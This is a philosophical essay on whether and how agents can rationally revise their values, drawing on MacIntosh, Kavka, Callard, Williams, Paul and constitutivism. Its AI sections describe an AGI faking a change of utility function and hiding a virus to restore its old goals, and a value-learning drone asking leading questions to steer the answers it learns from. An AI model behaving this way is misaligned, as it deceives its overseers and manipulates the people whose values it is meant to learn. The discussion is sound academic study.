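Almost any value could pass this test. If a blow to the head gave Ann a passion for counting blades of grass, the passion would make her more likely to count them. MacIntosh can reply that a rational value must also have replaced the agent's earlier values in a way they allowed. But he is less sure what to say about changes nobody chooses, such as those that come with growing up. He holds that we can't call such a change irrational if the person couldn't avoid it, and that she should serve the old value while she has it and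 the new one afterwards. In a footnote, he leaves open whether she should instead keep serving the last value she held rationally.

On the main version of the theory, values an agent expects to acquire don't yet give her reasons to act. MacIntosh describes someone who wants a demanding career but expects to develop a strong desire for children. She should train for a less demanding career, because the later desire would probably ruin the one she most wants and leave her with temporary jobs. She treats the desire as an obstacle, much as she would treat a coming illness. Similarly, Parfit's Russian nobleman is right to protect the peasants' land while he is a socialist and to ask for it back once he isn't.

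### Deterrence and the chance to change back

A paradox Gregory Kavka published in 1978 concerns an agent who has replaced a value and could still return to it. The leader of a nuclear power wants as few people as possible to die. An enemy is likely to attack unless she resolves to retaliate, and it would detect a bluff. But if the enemy did attack, retaliation would kill millions more and save nobody.

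We can illustrate the case with invented numbers. If she does not resolve to retaliate, there is a 50% chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people, so she should expect 50 million deaths. If she does, the chance of an attack falls to 1%, but her retaliation would double the number of deaths to 200 million, so she should expect 2 million. Her wish to save lives therefore gives her a reason to resolve to retaliate, even though it would also give her a reason not to retaliate if an attack came.

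Kavka thought that a rational leader with good values could not simply form this intention. She could hand the decision to a machine, or arrange for someone to alter her, but he regarded her altering herself as a kind of corruption. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks she should come to prefer retaliating after an attack. This looks like corruption by the standard of her old preferences, but those preferences favoured the change.

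Suppose the enemy attacks anyway, and she has a minute to return to her old values before giving the order. She changed her values to prevent an attack, but she now wants retaliation for its own sake, so she still wants it after prevention has failed. Returning to her old values would stop her from retaliating, so she refuses. Likewise, after Bob has cooperated, Ann will decline to go back to wanting only points. Gauthier's disposition lacked this stability, and without it neither Bob nor the enemy would have been convinced.

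The same stability makes the leader dangerous. MacIntosh tries to limit the damage by recommending the smallest change that will work. She should want to retaliate only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred, and in every other situation she should go on wanting as few deaths as possible. If she learns that the enemy had already committed itself irrevocably to attacking, she won't retaliate. But if the enemy could have been deterred and attacked anyway, she will kill 100 million people for no further purpose, and MacIntosh accepts that this is rational.

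Parfit's position on the robbery suggests instead that it may be rational for the leader to acquire the preference but irrational to act on it. The disagreement is about the standard for judging her act. If we judge it by what she wants at the time, retaliating is rational, but if we use a standard that doesn't change with her preferences, such as her own good or the number of deaths, her new preference makes no difference to whether it is rational.

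The theory also allows agents to change back. Suppose the leader's generals will hand over the launch codes only to someone who hates killing, so the enemy will escape unless she regains her old values. If the generals would then retaliate themselves, her desire for retaliation would give her a reason to abandon that desire.

### Schmidtz's new end

Bob and the enemy both react to what they can see of someone's preferences. David Schmidtz argues that adopting a new end can also be useful because of its effect on the person who adopts it. MacIntosh retells Schmidtz's example of a man whose only aim is to stay alive. Having only one goal makes the man bored and careless, and predators may catch him. So he comes to want to raise children, because he will need to stay alive to look after them. Raising them is a separate goal from survival, since he might one day die to save them.

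MacIntosh replies that a fully rational man wouldn't need the new end. If he wants survival more than anything, he already has all the motivation he needs, and being bored or careless about it is irrational. The example shows how someone might manage a failure of rationality, as a weak-willed person might lock away the biscuits. MacIntosh grants that Schmidtz gives a good picture of how real people can be rational.

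This reply assumes that boredom is a failure of rationality. MacIntosh reports Tori McGeer's suggestion that boredom may be more like exhaustion, which is neither rational nor irrational, and he leaves the general question open. If she is right, a perfectly rational man could get bored and have a good reason to want children.

Kate is a harder case for MacIntosh's reply, because her enjoyment of her work doesn't depend on any failure of rationality. She enjoys writing because she cares about her books, and wanting to be happy wouldn't have the same effect, however rational she was. Her enjoyment also doesn't depend on anyone else knowing what she wants. MacIntosh's general theory can allow for her case, because he says only that an agent should keep its values if their sole effect is to produce its own actions, and Kate's love of her books also affects how much she enjoys writing them.

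### Valuing something because it would pay

MacIntosh assumes that Ann can come to prefer cooperation because she sees that the preference would be useful. But suppose someone offers you money to believe that the moon is hollow. You might want to believe it, but the money isn't evidence that it's true. Similarly, the fact that a preference for retaliation would save lives seems to be a reason to want the preference, but not a reason to prefer retaliation. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argued that people can't desire at will.

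Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel sick for a while, but you don't have to drink it to collect the money. By tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you can form the intention.

MacIntosh thinks you should come to prefer drinking this particular glass of toxin, because you will then get the money and drink it willingly. He accepts that adopting a belief for money would be irrational, because beliefs have to follow the evidence. But he thinks basic preferences, which are for things we want for their own sake, don't have to meet a similar standard. Someone born with a taste for chocolate, for example, needs no reason for it. He concludes that an ideally rational agent's preferences would change as soon as she saw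 the advantage, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence.

People may need no reason to like chocolate, but it doesn't follow that they can start to like it for whatever reason they please. The natural response to the offer is to *want to want* the toxin, which isn't the same as wanting it. MacIntosh replies to this objection that in these unusual situations, an argument that a preference is worth having is also an argument that its object is worth preferring, but that is what the objector denies.

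His other reply is more convincing. An agent who can't change her preferences directly can use conditioning or some other indirect method, and weigh its drawbacks when deciding whether it is worthwhile. This may not help someone who has to want the toxin by midnight, but Ingrid has two years and has already moved to another town. Even if she can't stop caring at will, she can use indirect methods such as leaving a committee and cancelling a newsletter.

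### When a machine would change its utility function

A program that can edit its own code may not face this problem. One of Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation is a system that could make its threats credible by changing its utility function and showing the result to an opponent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the idea for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They expect three conditions to cover most cases in which such a system would want to change its function:

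1. It expects to do better by its old function if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its function.

They make an exception for a system that gets utility directly from the change. Kate's case doesn't fit the second and third conditions either, but a machine may not need to enjoy its work.

One of their examples resembles the driver in the desert. A system promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has nothing to gain by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise. The system would do better if it visibly gave itself a large penalty for breaking its word. In another example, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless it meets another agent like itself. A system that wants paperclips and expects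 to meet enemies might even make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to hurt it and there would be more paperclips.

Miller and colleagues think that how much a system will change its goals depends on its surroundings. A system far more powerful than any other has no reason to change them. One that has to deal with a few powerful agents will probably change them somewhat. If many systems with the same technology compete for scarce resources, can't coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind, they will give up almost all of their original goals to influence one another. The last prediction is the most speculative because it requires all those conditions at once.

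The changes would also depend on how well a system understood game theory. Miller and colleagues therefore deny that Bostrom's claim, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, holds in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that almost every combination is possible in some environment.

The third condition may be hard to meet. A system would usually do better if it could persuade others that it had changed without changing, so others will look for evidence that is difficult to fake. The system might also change sincerely but first hide a virus that would later restore its old function. Once it had changed, it would have a reason to find and remove the virus, because it would no longer want its old function back. The effort of searching makes the change less attractive in the first place, and so does potential allies' worry about the virus.

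A series of value changes can also turn out very badly by the system's original values, even if each change is rational when the system makes it. Miller and colleagues imagine a system that wants only paperclips and allies with one that wants only thumbtacks. To secure each other's trust, both change their utility functions to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their current functions, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peacetime outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the first system ends up wanting there to be no paperclips at all.

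MacIntosh's theory requires both changes. Miller and colleagues think that a system would try to prevent this when it first changed its function, by giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function. Its ally would presumably want a similar guarantee about thumbtacks. They expect that a system with this protection might gradually care less about paperclips under heavy competition, but would probably never stop caring about them completely.

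## Revising values for reasons

Odile took the drug because it would bring the town more concerts, not because she had come to think that gardens were better than concerts. People usually hope to change their values in a different way. Ingrid might spend a year reading and arguing about the river, and conclude that it had never been worth so much of her life. She would then be revising a value for a reason that concerned the river, not the advantages of no longer caring about it.

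A dilemma suggests that nobody can do this with the values that matter most to them:

- If the new values follow from the old ones, nothing fundamental has changed. Ingrid has only worked out what she was already committed to.
- If the new values don't follow from the old ones, she had no reason to adopt them. The change happened to her, as an illness might.

### From Strawson to Callard

The dilemma goes back to a 1994 paper by Galen Strawson on moral responsibility. He argued that people act as they do because of the way they are, so they are ultimately responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the way they are. For that, they would have had to choose their character using values or principles they already held. They would have to be responsible for those values or principles too, and so on back to infancy.

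In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts this argument to the acquisition of values. She considers someone who values an end and discovers a means to it. Suppose Ingrid values the safety of the people in her valley and discovers that a dam would protect them from floods. If she had no feelings about dams, coming to want one would be ordinary reasoning about means. But she has hated dams all her life. Callard asks why such a person would embrace the means instead of giving up the end. If Ingrid cared about safety more than she hated dams, she is applying a ranking she already had. If nothing she valued settled the matter, she chose on a whim, and the result isn't her own work. The same dilemma applies to the earlier change by which she came to care about safety.

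Callard asks whether people can create themselves, but our question is narrower. If Ingrid accepts the dam for the sake of safety and still hates it, she has made a trade-off. But if her concern for safety leads her to stop hating it, she has lost an attitude that she didn't hold as a means to anything else. So her old values can explain why she lost a final value without showing that she still has it. The dilemma is a greater threat to the values that explain the change.

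The regress is also less worrying here than in Strawson's paper. According to *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, his argument ultimately rests on intuitions about moral responsibility. A juror who changes her mind because of a fingerprint has a reason to do so, although she didn't create her standards of evidence. Ingrid may likewise have a reason to revise a value without being responsible for every value she started with.

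Callard raises another difficulty. Suppose that Ingrid has exactly three values: the river, her family and honesty. If she asks whether the river is worth caring about, she will answer partly as someone who cares about it. She can ask instead whether a person who valued only family and honesty should care about the river, but she isn't that person, so the answer doesn't tell her what to value. She might conclude that her concern for the river fits badly with everything else she values. Callard points out that this is only a judgement about what she *ought* to value. She could make it and go on caring. (On Watson's account of valuing, the judgement would come closer to being the loss.)

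### What deliberation can add and remove

In a 1979 paper on internal and external reasons, Bernard Williams argued that deliberation can strongly influence what people want. He called everything that can motivate an agent the agent's subjective motivational set, or S, which includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, as well as desires. On his view, someone has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from her S.

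Deliberation in this sense includes finding means to an end, but someone can also deliberate about how to combine two projects or what would count as an entertaining evening. Williams also thought that imagination could create new desires and remove old ones. A person may want something only because he hasn't properly imagined what it would be like.

Ingrid, for example, may always have pictured the river as it was when she was six, with her father fishing from the bank. One evening she makes herself picture the stretch the campaign could actually save, a straightened channel below a quarry. Nothing in the picture appeals to her, and over the next few weeks her concern weakens, even though she hasn't learned that the river is a poor means to something else.

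Williams illustrated the limits of deliberation with Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams held that if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from what he cares about to enlisting, he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family says.

The obvious objection is that deliberation from S can only bring out what S already contained. Williams could reply that imagining something isn't like deducing a conclusion, and that two people with the same S might respond differently to the quarry. But then it is unclear whether the picture gave Ingrid a reason or merely affected her, as a bad night's sleep might. Williams accepted that rational deliberation has no sharp boundary.

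Korsgaard raised a different objection in 1986: Williams's condition limits people's reasons only if we already know what deliberation can lead them to. If Kant was right that anyone can reason their way to the moral law, then people can do so from any S, and the condition excludes no moral reasons.

### Making an end more specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in an essay of the early 1960s, *Deliberation is of Ends*, and Henry Richardson gave a detailed account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Many ends are vague, and Richardson argues that people can reason about them by making them more specific.

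Suppose engineers propose a turbine that sits in the current and needs no reservoir. Ingrid wants the river to run free, which could mean that the water has no machinery in it or that fish and silt can pass. She can't tell whether the turbine is compatible with her end until she decides what the end is, so this isn't a question about means. Richardson would have her look for the version that best fits her other ends. She cares about the salmon and would like the village to have cheap power, so she settles on free passage for fish and silt and stops opposing the turbine.

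A critic will ask what makes this version the right one. If Ingrid's other ends determine it, she has only worked out the consequences of what she valued before, and if several versions fit equally well, she has picked one arbitrarily. Richardson can answer that none of her ends is a fixed premise, since she may adjust her wish for cheap power to suit the river as well as the other way round. That is a fair description of how people often think, and it makes it seem too simple to say that the new version follows from her old values. But a more specific version of an end is still a version of that end, so specification alone wouldn't lead her to stop valuing the river.

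*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) mathematically models a similar process, which it calls refinement. An agent starts with coarse options and can split one into more detailed options she hadn't considered. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Sharing it and fighting over it look equally good to each of them, since one person's gain seems to be the other's loss. Then they think about why they want the orange. The arborist wants the seeds, to propagate the tree, and the baker wants the rind for its zest. "Share the orange" now splits into two options. Giving the fruit to the arborist and the rind to the baker is better for both than fighting, and the reverse is worse for both.

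There is a proof that an agent who can refine her best option should expect to gain by doing so, on two conditions. She must be uncertain about what she will find, and her present valuation of the option must equal the valuation she expects, on average, to have after thinking about it. She gains because she can choose the best part of the option instead of accepting the average of its parts.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ingrid values campaigning for the river at 5 and volunteering at the hospital at 4. If she thinks harder, campaigning will split into fighting dams and cleaning up the water, to which she gives equal weight. She considers two results equally likely:

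- Fighting dams turns out to be worth 9 and cleaning up the water 5. She fights dams and gets 9.
- Both turn out to be worth 3. She goes to the hospital and gets 4.

The averages for campaigning are 7 and 3, so she is right to value it at 5 now. But if she thinks before choosing, she can expect (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5. So she should think first, although there is an even chance that thinking will end her campaign.

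The theorem ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. It also doesn't apply if she expects reflection to push her valuation in a particular direction, as she might if the dam company's lawyer were guiding it. London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from more drastic changes because refinement makes something the agent already endorses more precise. The arborist presumably cared about propagating rare trees before he saw the orange. Their model therefore fits only the half of the dilemma in which new values follow from old ones, but it gives people a good reason to revise their values in that way.

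### Reasons that do not depend on desires

Thomas Nagel denied that a reason must start from something the agent wants. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he gives the example of someone who will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel thought she has a reason to start learning now, even if the lessons would serve none of her present desires.

If he was right, the dilemma overlooks the possibility that the facts could give Ingrid a reason to change her values even if the change does not follow from her old ones. Suppose she learns that without a dam the next great flood will probably drown people downstream. On a view like Nagel's, that is a reason for anyone to care less about keeping the river undammed.

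Humeans, who follow David Hume in holding that reason alone can't move anyone to act, will reply that the news affects Ingrid because she already cares about people. Someone who cared only about the river could understand the facts fully and still oppose the dam. She would be callous, but Humeans would see no mistake in her reasoning.

Nagel argued that the presence of a desire doesn't show that the reasoning began with one. A traveller who signs up for Italian lessons wants to take them, but she may want to because she has recognised a reason, whereas hunger simply arrives. The Humean answers that reasoning can't end in a new desire unless it started partly from another desire, perhaps the traveller's desire for her life to go well. Both sides can describe this traveller, but they disagree about one who knows that she will need Italian and feels no inclination to learn any. Nagel thought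 that such a person fails to treat her future as being as real as her present, while the Humean thinks that she just doesn't care about it.

For a clearer case, Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Monday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Many people find this preference irrational, and if it is, coherence isn't the only standard for judging ends. Sharon Street replied in 2009 that if we imagine such a creature in enough detail, with consistent attitudes, it seems very strange but not mistaken.

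Invented cases like this matter because real ones rarely separate the two views. Almost everyone cares about strangers drowning. Even if Nagel was right about the flood, Ingrid could recognise the reason and still feel as strongly about the river as before.

### Acting on a reason one only partly grasps

Callard's own answer to the dilemma is that it assumes the wrong direction of dependence. She extracts two requirements from it:

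- **Continuity:** The standards that apply to the earlier self and those that apply to the later self must depend on each other in some way.
- **Novelty:** The later self must have a value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values.

These conflict only if the earlier self is the source of the standards. Callard thinks that when someone works towards a new value, the later self is the source. She calls this work aspiration.

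Callard's main example is a student who wants to learn to love classical music. The student seeks her teacher's approval, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a film instead, and pinches herself to stay awake. A music lover does none of this. Callard argues that the student's behaviour makes sense only as an early, defective version of the music lover's, and that we should judge it by how well it leads to loving music. The student has an inkling of what is good about music and knows that it is only an inkling. Callard calls her reason for learning proleptic, meaning that part of it appeals to her as she is now, and she will fully understand the rest only once she has become a music lover.

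On this view, the student's present desires cause her to go to the concert and her later self only supplies the standard, so the future doesn't cause the past. Callard considers whether the value of music could supply the standard without any later self. She replies that pinching oneself isn't a normal response to music, and that we can recognise it as a response to music only by seeing what it is meant to develop into.

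Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, agrees that Callard has identified a real phenomenon but finds her theory of it baffling. As Wolfson reads her, one side of a proleptic reason is an ordinary reason a music student already has, such as pleasing her teacher, and the other is a reason she doesn't have yet. Neither side is a partial grasp of what is good about music. He also complains that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits but have no real desire to engage in them. A student who already enjoys a few bars and wants to hear more seems less mysterious than such an aspirant.

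Another problem is deciding which later selves deserve this authority. Someone who works hard at becoming devoted to a cult may later approve of every step that led there. The hedonistic chess program would approve of its edit too. Callard's student hopes her later self will understand more than she does now, but the later self's approval doesn't prove that it does.

Callard says people can also aspire to lose a value. Some couples who could not imagine a future without children work past the sadness of infertility and come to embrace the freedom of a life without them. Ingrid fits this description if she has an inkling of what is good about a quiet life and is trying to see it better, but not if she merely wants to feel nothing when she hears about a dam, because indifference wouldn't help her see anything better.

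### Learning which utility function is one's own

In these accounts a person's values change. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out the agent mentioned earlier, which has a pool of possible utility functions and is uncertain which of them is its own. If h is a complete history of its actions and observations, it scores an action a by

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

The first sum runs over possible histories and the second over the utility functions in the pool. The agent judges each possible future using the probabilities it would hold if that future came about.

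*value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, uses the example of a delivery drone that starts with equal weight on two utility functions. Suppose one function gives 10 for leaving a parcel at the customer's house and 0 for leaving it at her office, and the other does the reverse. Both give 6 for leaving it with a neighbour. At first the house and the office each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so the drone chooses the neighbour.

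Then the customer sends a message to say that she is at work. The drone thinks that she would send it with probability 0.8 if the office function is correct and 0.2 if the house function is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the office function is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The office is now worth 8, the neighbour 6 and the house 2, so the drone flies to the office.

This looks more like a change of belief than a change of value, because the pool of functions and the rule for updating stayed the same. We could combine them into one function that scores every history by the weighted average in the formula, and the drone was maximising that function all along.

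It is harder to say what Ingrid would be learning. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning from learning *about*. A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. It learns about something if it updates an internal representation of that thing to match it. If Ingrid stopped caring years ago and only now notices, she has learned about her values, but they haven't changed this year. If the year of reading altered what she cares about, her values have changed. She might not be able to tell which happened.

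Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a way to treat even a change of mind about what is right as a discovery. It holds that what is right, for a given person at a given time, is what her present way of deciding would lead to if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. For example, someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might think he does it out of goodness, then change his mind when he sees how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. On this view, he has corrected a mistake about what is right. A pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right, because what is right depends on how he decides now, before taking it.

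The theory requires a distinction between valid arguments and things that merely change people's minds. Arbital suggests basing it on conditions we would ourselves endorse, but then the distinction again depends on the person's existing standards. It does still help with Ingrid. An argument about salmon could show her that she had overrated the river. Moving to a distant town would wear down her concern whether or not the river mattered, so in this respect the move resembles the pill. But if she has already been persuaded, she may need the move only to make her feelings match her new judgment.

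Learning can also go wrong when the learner has a stake in the result. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examines when an agent's present values will bias the values it later learns. Suppose that a correct delivery to the house now scores only 6, one to the office still scores 10, and the drone treats the customer's answer as settling which function is correct. With a neutral question, it expects each answer half the time, for an average of 8. If it can word the question so that she always says "office", it expects 10, so it has an incentive to ask the leading question. *Reward function learning the value function* makes the general point that a learning process an agent can influence has different properties from one it can't. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. People are open to the same temptation. If Ingrid is tired and discusses the river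 only with friends who always thought the campaign a waste of time, she may hear good arguments, but which ones she hears will depend on her tiredness.

### Values stated in a false picture of the world

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when an agent's values refer to things that turn out not to exist as the agent supposed. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it could no longer use its goal to decide what to do.

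De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one and applying the old utility function to the translation. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five locations.

A program looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. It starts from random guesses and improves them step by step. The best result from ten runs was:

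| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent therefore gives a utility of 1 to the fifth location and 0 to the others, and stands at the right-hand end as before, which seems correct.

The method is less convincing for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations. The translation gives a utility of 1 to the new fourth location and about 0.5 to the new third. This is right if the agent wanted to be next to the right-hand end, but wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left-hand end. In a corridor of four these were the same place, so the old utility function couldn't distinguish between them. Someone would have to work out which of the two the agent had wanted, or choose one if the original goal had never settled it. De Blanc doesn't claim to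 have solved the problem, and calls his method ad hoc.

Sometimes a value is easy to repair. If someone values heat and learns that heat is not a basic ingredient of the world, Arbital recommends valuing disordered kinetic energy instead, which is what heat is. Losing a religious faith, the human example in LessWrong's *ontological crisis*, is harder because a believer's goals may stop making sense, leaving her to put together a new set. Or suppose Ingrid wants to protect a natural river, then learns that engineers dug the whole channel in 1840. She might decide that she cares about flowing water and herons, even in an artificial channel, or she might feel that there was never anything to protect.

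Her old values don't determine which of these she should do. But the fact that nothing fits the old concern's description is an excellent reason to revise it. The dilemma requires a reason to adopt new values, but someone who gives up a value may need only a reason against it.

### Values nobody can assess beforehand

Ingrid can at least think about the channel before deciding what it means to her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes experiences that can't be assessed in advance because they teach something a person can't learn any other way and also change what that person cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child.

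Suppose that Ingrid's daughter is deciding whether to have a child. She gives a life without children a utility of 50. To compare the options, she also needs a utility for life as a parent, and according to Paul she can't supply one, because she doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her. One could reply, in a way of a kind Pettigrew has defended, by treating her like the drone, as uncertain between possible utilities. If surveys and friends lead her to give a 60% chance to 80 and a 40% chance to 20, parenthood has an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, which is more than 50, so she should have a child.

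Paul thinks that someone who chose this way would be letting other people's experience replace her own point of view on a very personal question. As with Ingrid's move, the 80 may also reflect the daughter's later values, while the same life might score 30 by her present ones. Paul suggests that she could choose based on whether she wants to discover what she will become. That would give her a present reason to make the change, but it wouldn't assess the values she would acquire. Someone who becomes a parent for this reason, knowing that some of her old values probably won't survive, would be giving them up without knowing what will replace them.

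Callard doubts that such changes usually depend on a single leap. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that people who are thinking of becoming parents imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children, and that the decision is only one part of a longer process. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* makes the related point that the literature on big decisions assumes a person decides to be changed and the change then happens by itself. Callard's account seems right about many parents, but it is less useful for explaining sudden changes, such as those that follow a near-death experience.

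### Agents that cannot foresee everything

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that any agent with limited foresight must sometimes change its values. She distinguishes three kinds of change:

- **Replacement:** Anna comes to think that animals matter morally and stops eating meat.
- **Development:** Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion as well.
- **Refinement:** Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

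The argument is that limited agents start with an incomplete picture of the world, so they will meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. When they form an attitude to such a situation, their values change.

An obvious objection is that a person may only be applying an old value to a new situation. Someone who first hears about artificial wombs may judge them by her existing concern for children. Ammann considers a version of this objection in which shallow values change and fundamental ones stay fixed. For example, when Garry learns to love poetry, he may only have found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann replies, much as Butler did to the egoist, that we learn nothing about any change from an explanation that is available for every change. Her reply doesn't show that any particular change is a change in fundamental values.

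The argument also gives more support to gaining values than to losing them. Bob and Clara gave up nothing, and only Anna replaced one attitude with another. Ammann says in a note that expected utility theory must treat any change of values as undesirable or irrational. This is too strong, because Odile maximised expected utility when she took the drug.

Ammann's test for a genuine change is whether it could have gone differently. If a child's hatred of violence was bound to turn into pacifism, the pacifism was already latent. But the same child might instead come to support a strong state that keeps the peace. A child who grows up among conscientious objectors meets different evidence and hears different arguments from one who lives through a civil war, so each may have good reasons for her view, even though both started by hating violence. The dilemma would return if the child's values could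 have developed either way in the same circumstances, because there would then seem to be no reason for the way they did.

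## Giving up all values at once

Odile lost her love of concerts but gained a love of gardens, and Ingrid will still care about her grandchildren when the river no longer matters to her. Each still values something, so their cases don't show that an agent could give up everything it values and still be an agent. Similarly, people can stay healthy after giving up any one food, but that doesn't mean they could give up all food.

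The expected utility formula seems to allow for an agent without values. Suppose an agent gives every outcome a utility of 1. Since the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, every action has an expected utility of 1, and the agent maximises expected utility whatever it does. Its preferences are also consistent, because it is indifferent between all outcomes. If someone gave this utility function to the realistic chess program, which scores the future by its current function, the program would have no reason to prefer one move to another or to resist having its old function restored.

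The program might still make moves at random, and whether it would still be an agent depends on whether that counts as choosing. The shopper who picked arbitrarily between identical tins at least wanted soup, whereas an agent with no values would have to pick arbitrarily even whether to enter the shop. Under MacIntosh's theory, such an agent may adopt any values, but it would have to pick the first of them arbitrarily too.

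Many philosophers think that an agent acts for reasons, and they doubt that someone who valued nothing could have any.

### Practical identities

Korsgaard defends a version of this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the fact that people can reflect on their impulses. If Ingrid feels like shouting at an engineer, she can ask herself whether to do it, and she needs some way to answer. Korsgaard thinks people answer such questions by consulting their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Ingrid is a campaigner, a grandmother and a neighbour, and each of these identities gives her reasons to do some things and not others.

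People can give up identities like these, and Ingrid is giving one up now. But according to Korsgaard, if she gave up all of them, she would no longer see herself as having any reason to do one thing rather than another.

This supports only a fairly weak conclusion. Even if Ingrid must have some identity at every moment, it may not have to be the same one, just as a shop must always have someone at the till but not always the same person. She could replace all her values over the years, as long as she always had some.

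Korsgaard wants a stronger conclusion, that there is one identity nobody can shed while they act for reasons. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ingrid needs particular identities because she is a human being, a reflective animal that can't act without reasons.
2. So when she treats any of these identities as giving her reasons, she treats that need as important.
3. So she values her own humanity, whatever else she values.

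The step from line 1 to line 2 is open to doubt. A diabetic needs insulin because she is ill, and she can value insulin without valuing her illness. Korsgaard could reply that Ingrid can't take her reasons seriously while thinking that it doesn't matter whether she has any. But perhaps Ingrid can keep her promises conscientiously and still find it a burden to need reasons, and even envy the heron because it can fish without needing any.

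### Asking whether to be an agent

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, so she thinks that some norms or aims come with being an agent. In her later work, the aim is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, and for J. David Velleman it is to make sense of what one does. If either is right, Ingrid will have at least that aim as long as she is an agent.

In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) defends the general strategy without choosing between these versions. He thinks agency differs from activities like chess in two ways. First, anyone who plays chess, runs a shop or joins a committee is also exercising agency. Second, nobody can put agency aside to consider whether it is worthwhile, as a chess player can with chess, because weighing reasons for and against something is part of what agents do.

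Suppose Ingrid tries to suspend all her commitments at once so she can decide from scratch which are worth keeping. According to Ferrero, she is still asking for reasons and is ready to act on the answer. He allows that her reflection might give her reasons to stop being an agent, and he leaves it to particular constitutivist theories to show otherwise.

Ferrero denies that an agent argues in a circle when she uses the standards of agency to decide whether to be an agent. She is asking only whether to go on guiding her conduct by those standards, and isn't using them to prove that they are the right standards for practical questions. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal even if nobody has a reason to play.

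Ferrero's argument shows more about agency than about values. Ingrid can't seriously ask what to care about without following some standards of reasoning, but it isn't obvious that she cares about those standards. A bored student can follow the rules of logic without caring about them. Ferrero notes that Velleman used to locate the aim of agency in processes below the level of the whole person. We don't usually say that people care about what such processes aim at.

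### Shmagents

David Enoch objected to constitutivism in a 2006 paper called *Agency, Shmagency*. He imagined a shmagent, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists say agents must have. When the shmagent is told that it isn't really acting, it replies that it is happy not to act and asks why it should be an agent. Enoch thought constitutivists can't answer, because all the reasons they offer apply only to agents.

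*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates the objection with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the best move in the game, but she should leave the building instead. On Enoch's view, the standards of agency are like those of chess, and they matter to someone only if she has a reason to be an agent.

Ferrero replies that a real shmagent couldn't ask for a reason, because anyone who asks for reasons and considers the answers is already an agent. A creature that was truly indifferent to reasons might happen to make the same sounds, but it wouldn't be asking for a reason, so it would pose no challenge.

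Enoch suggested that even if nobody can avoid playing the game of agency, someone could play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Being unable to escape a standard doesn't give a person a reason to accept it. Ferrero doubts that anyone can take part in agency half-heartedly. A prisoner forced to play chess at gunpoint can move the pieces without trying to win, but she is pretending for a purpose of her own. Someone who pretends to be an agent is also doing something on purpose, so she is still an agent.

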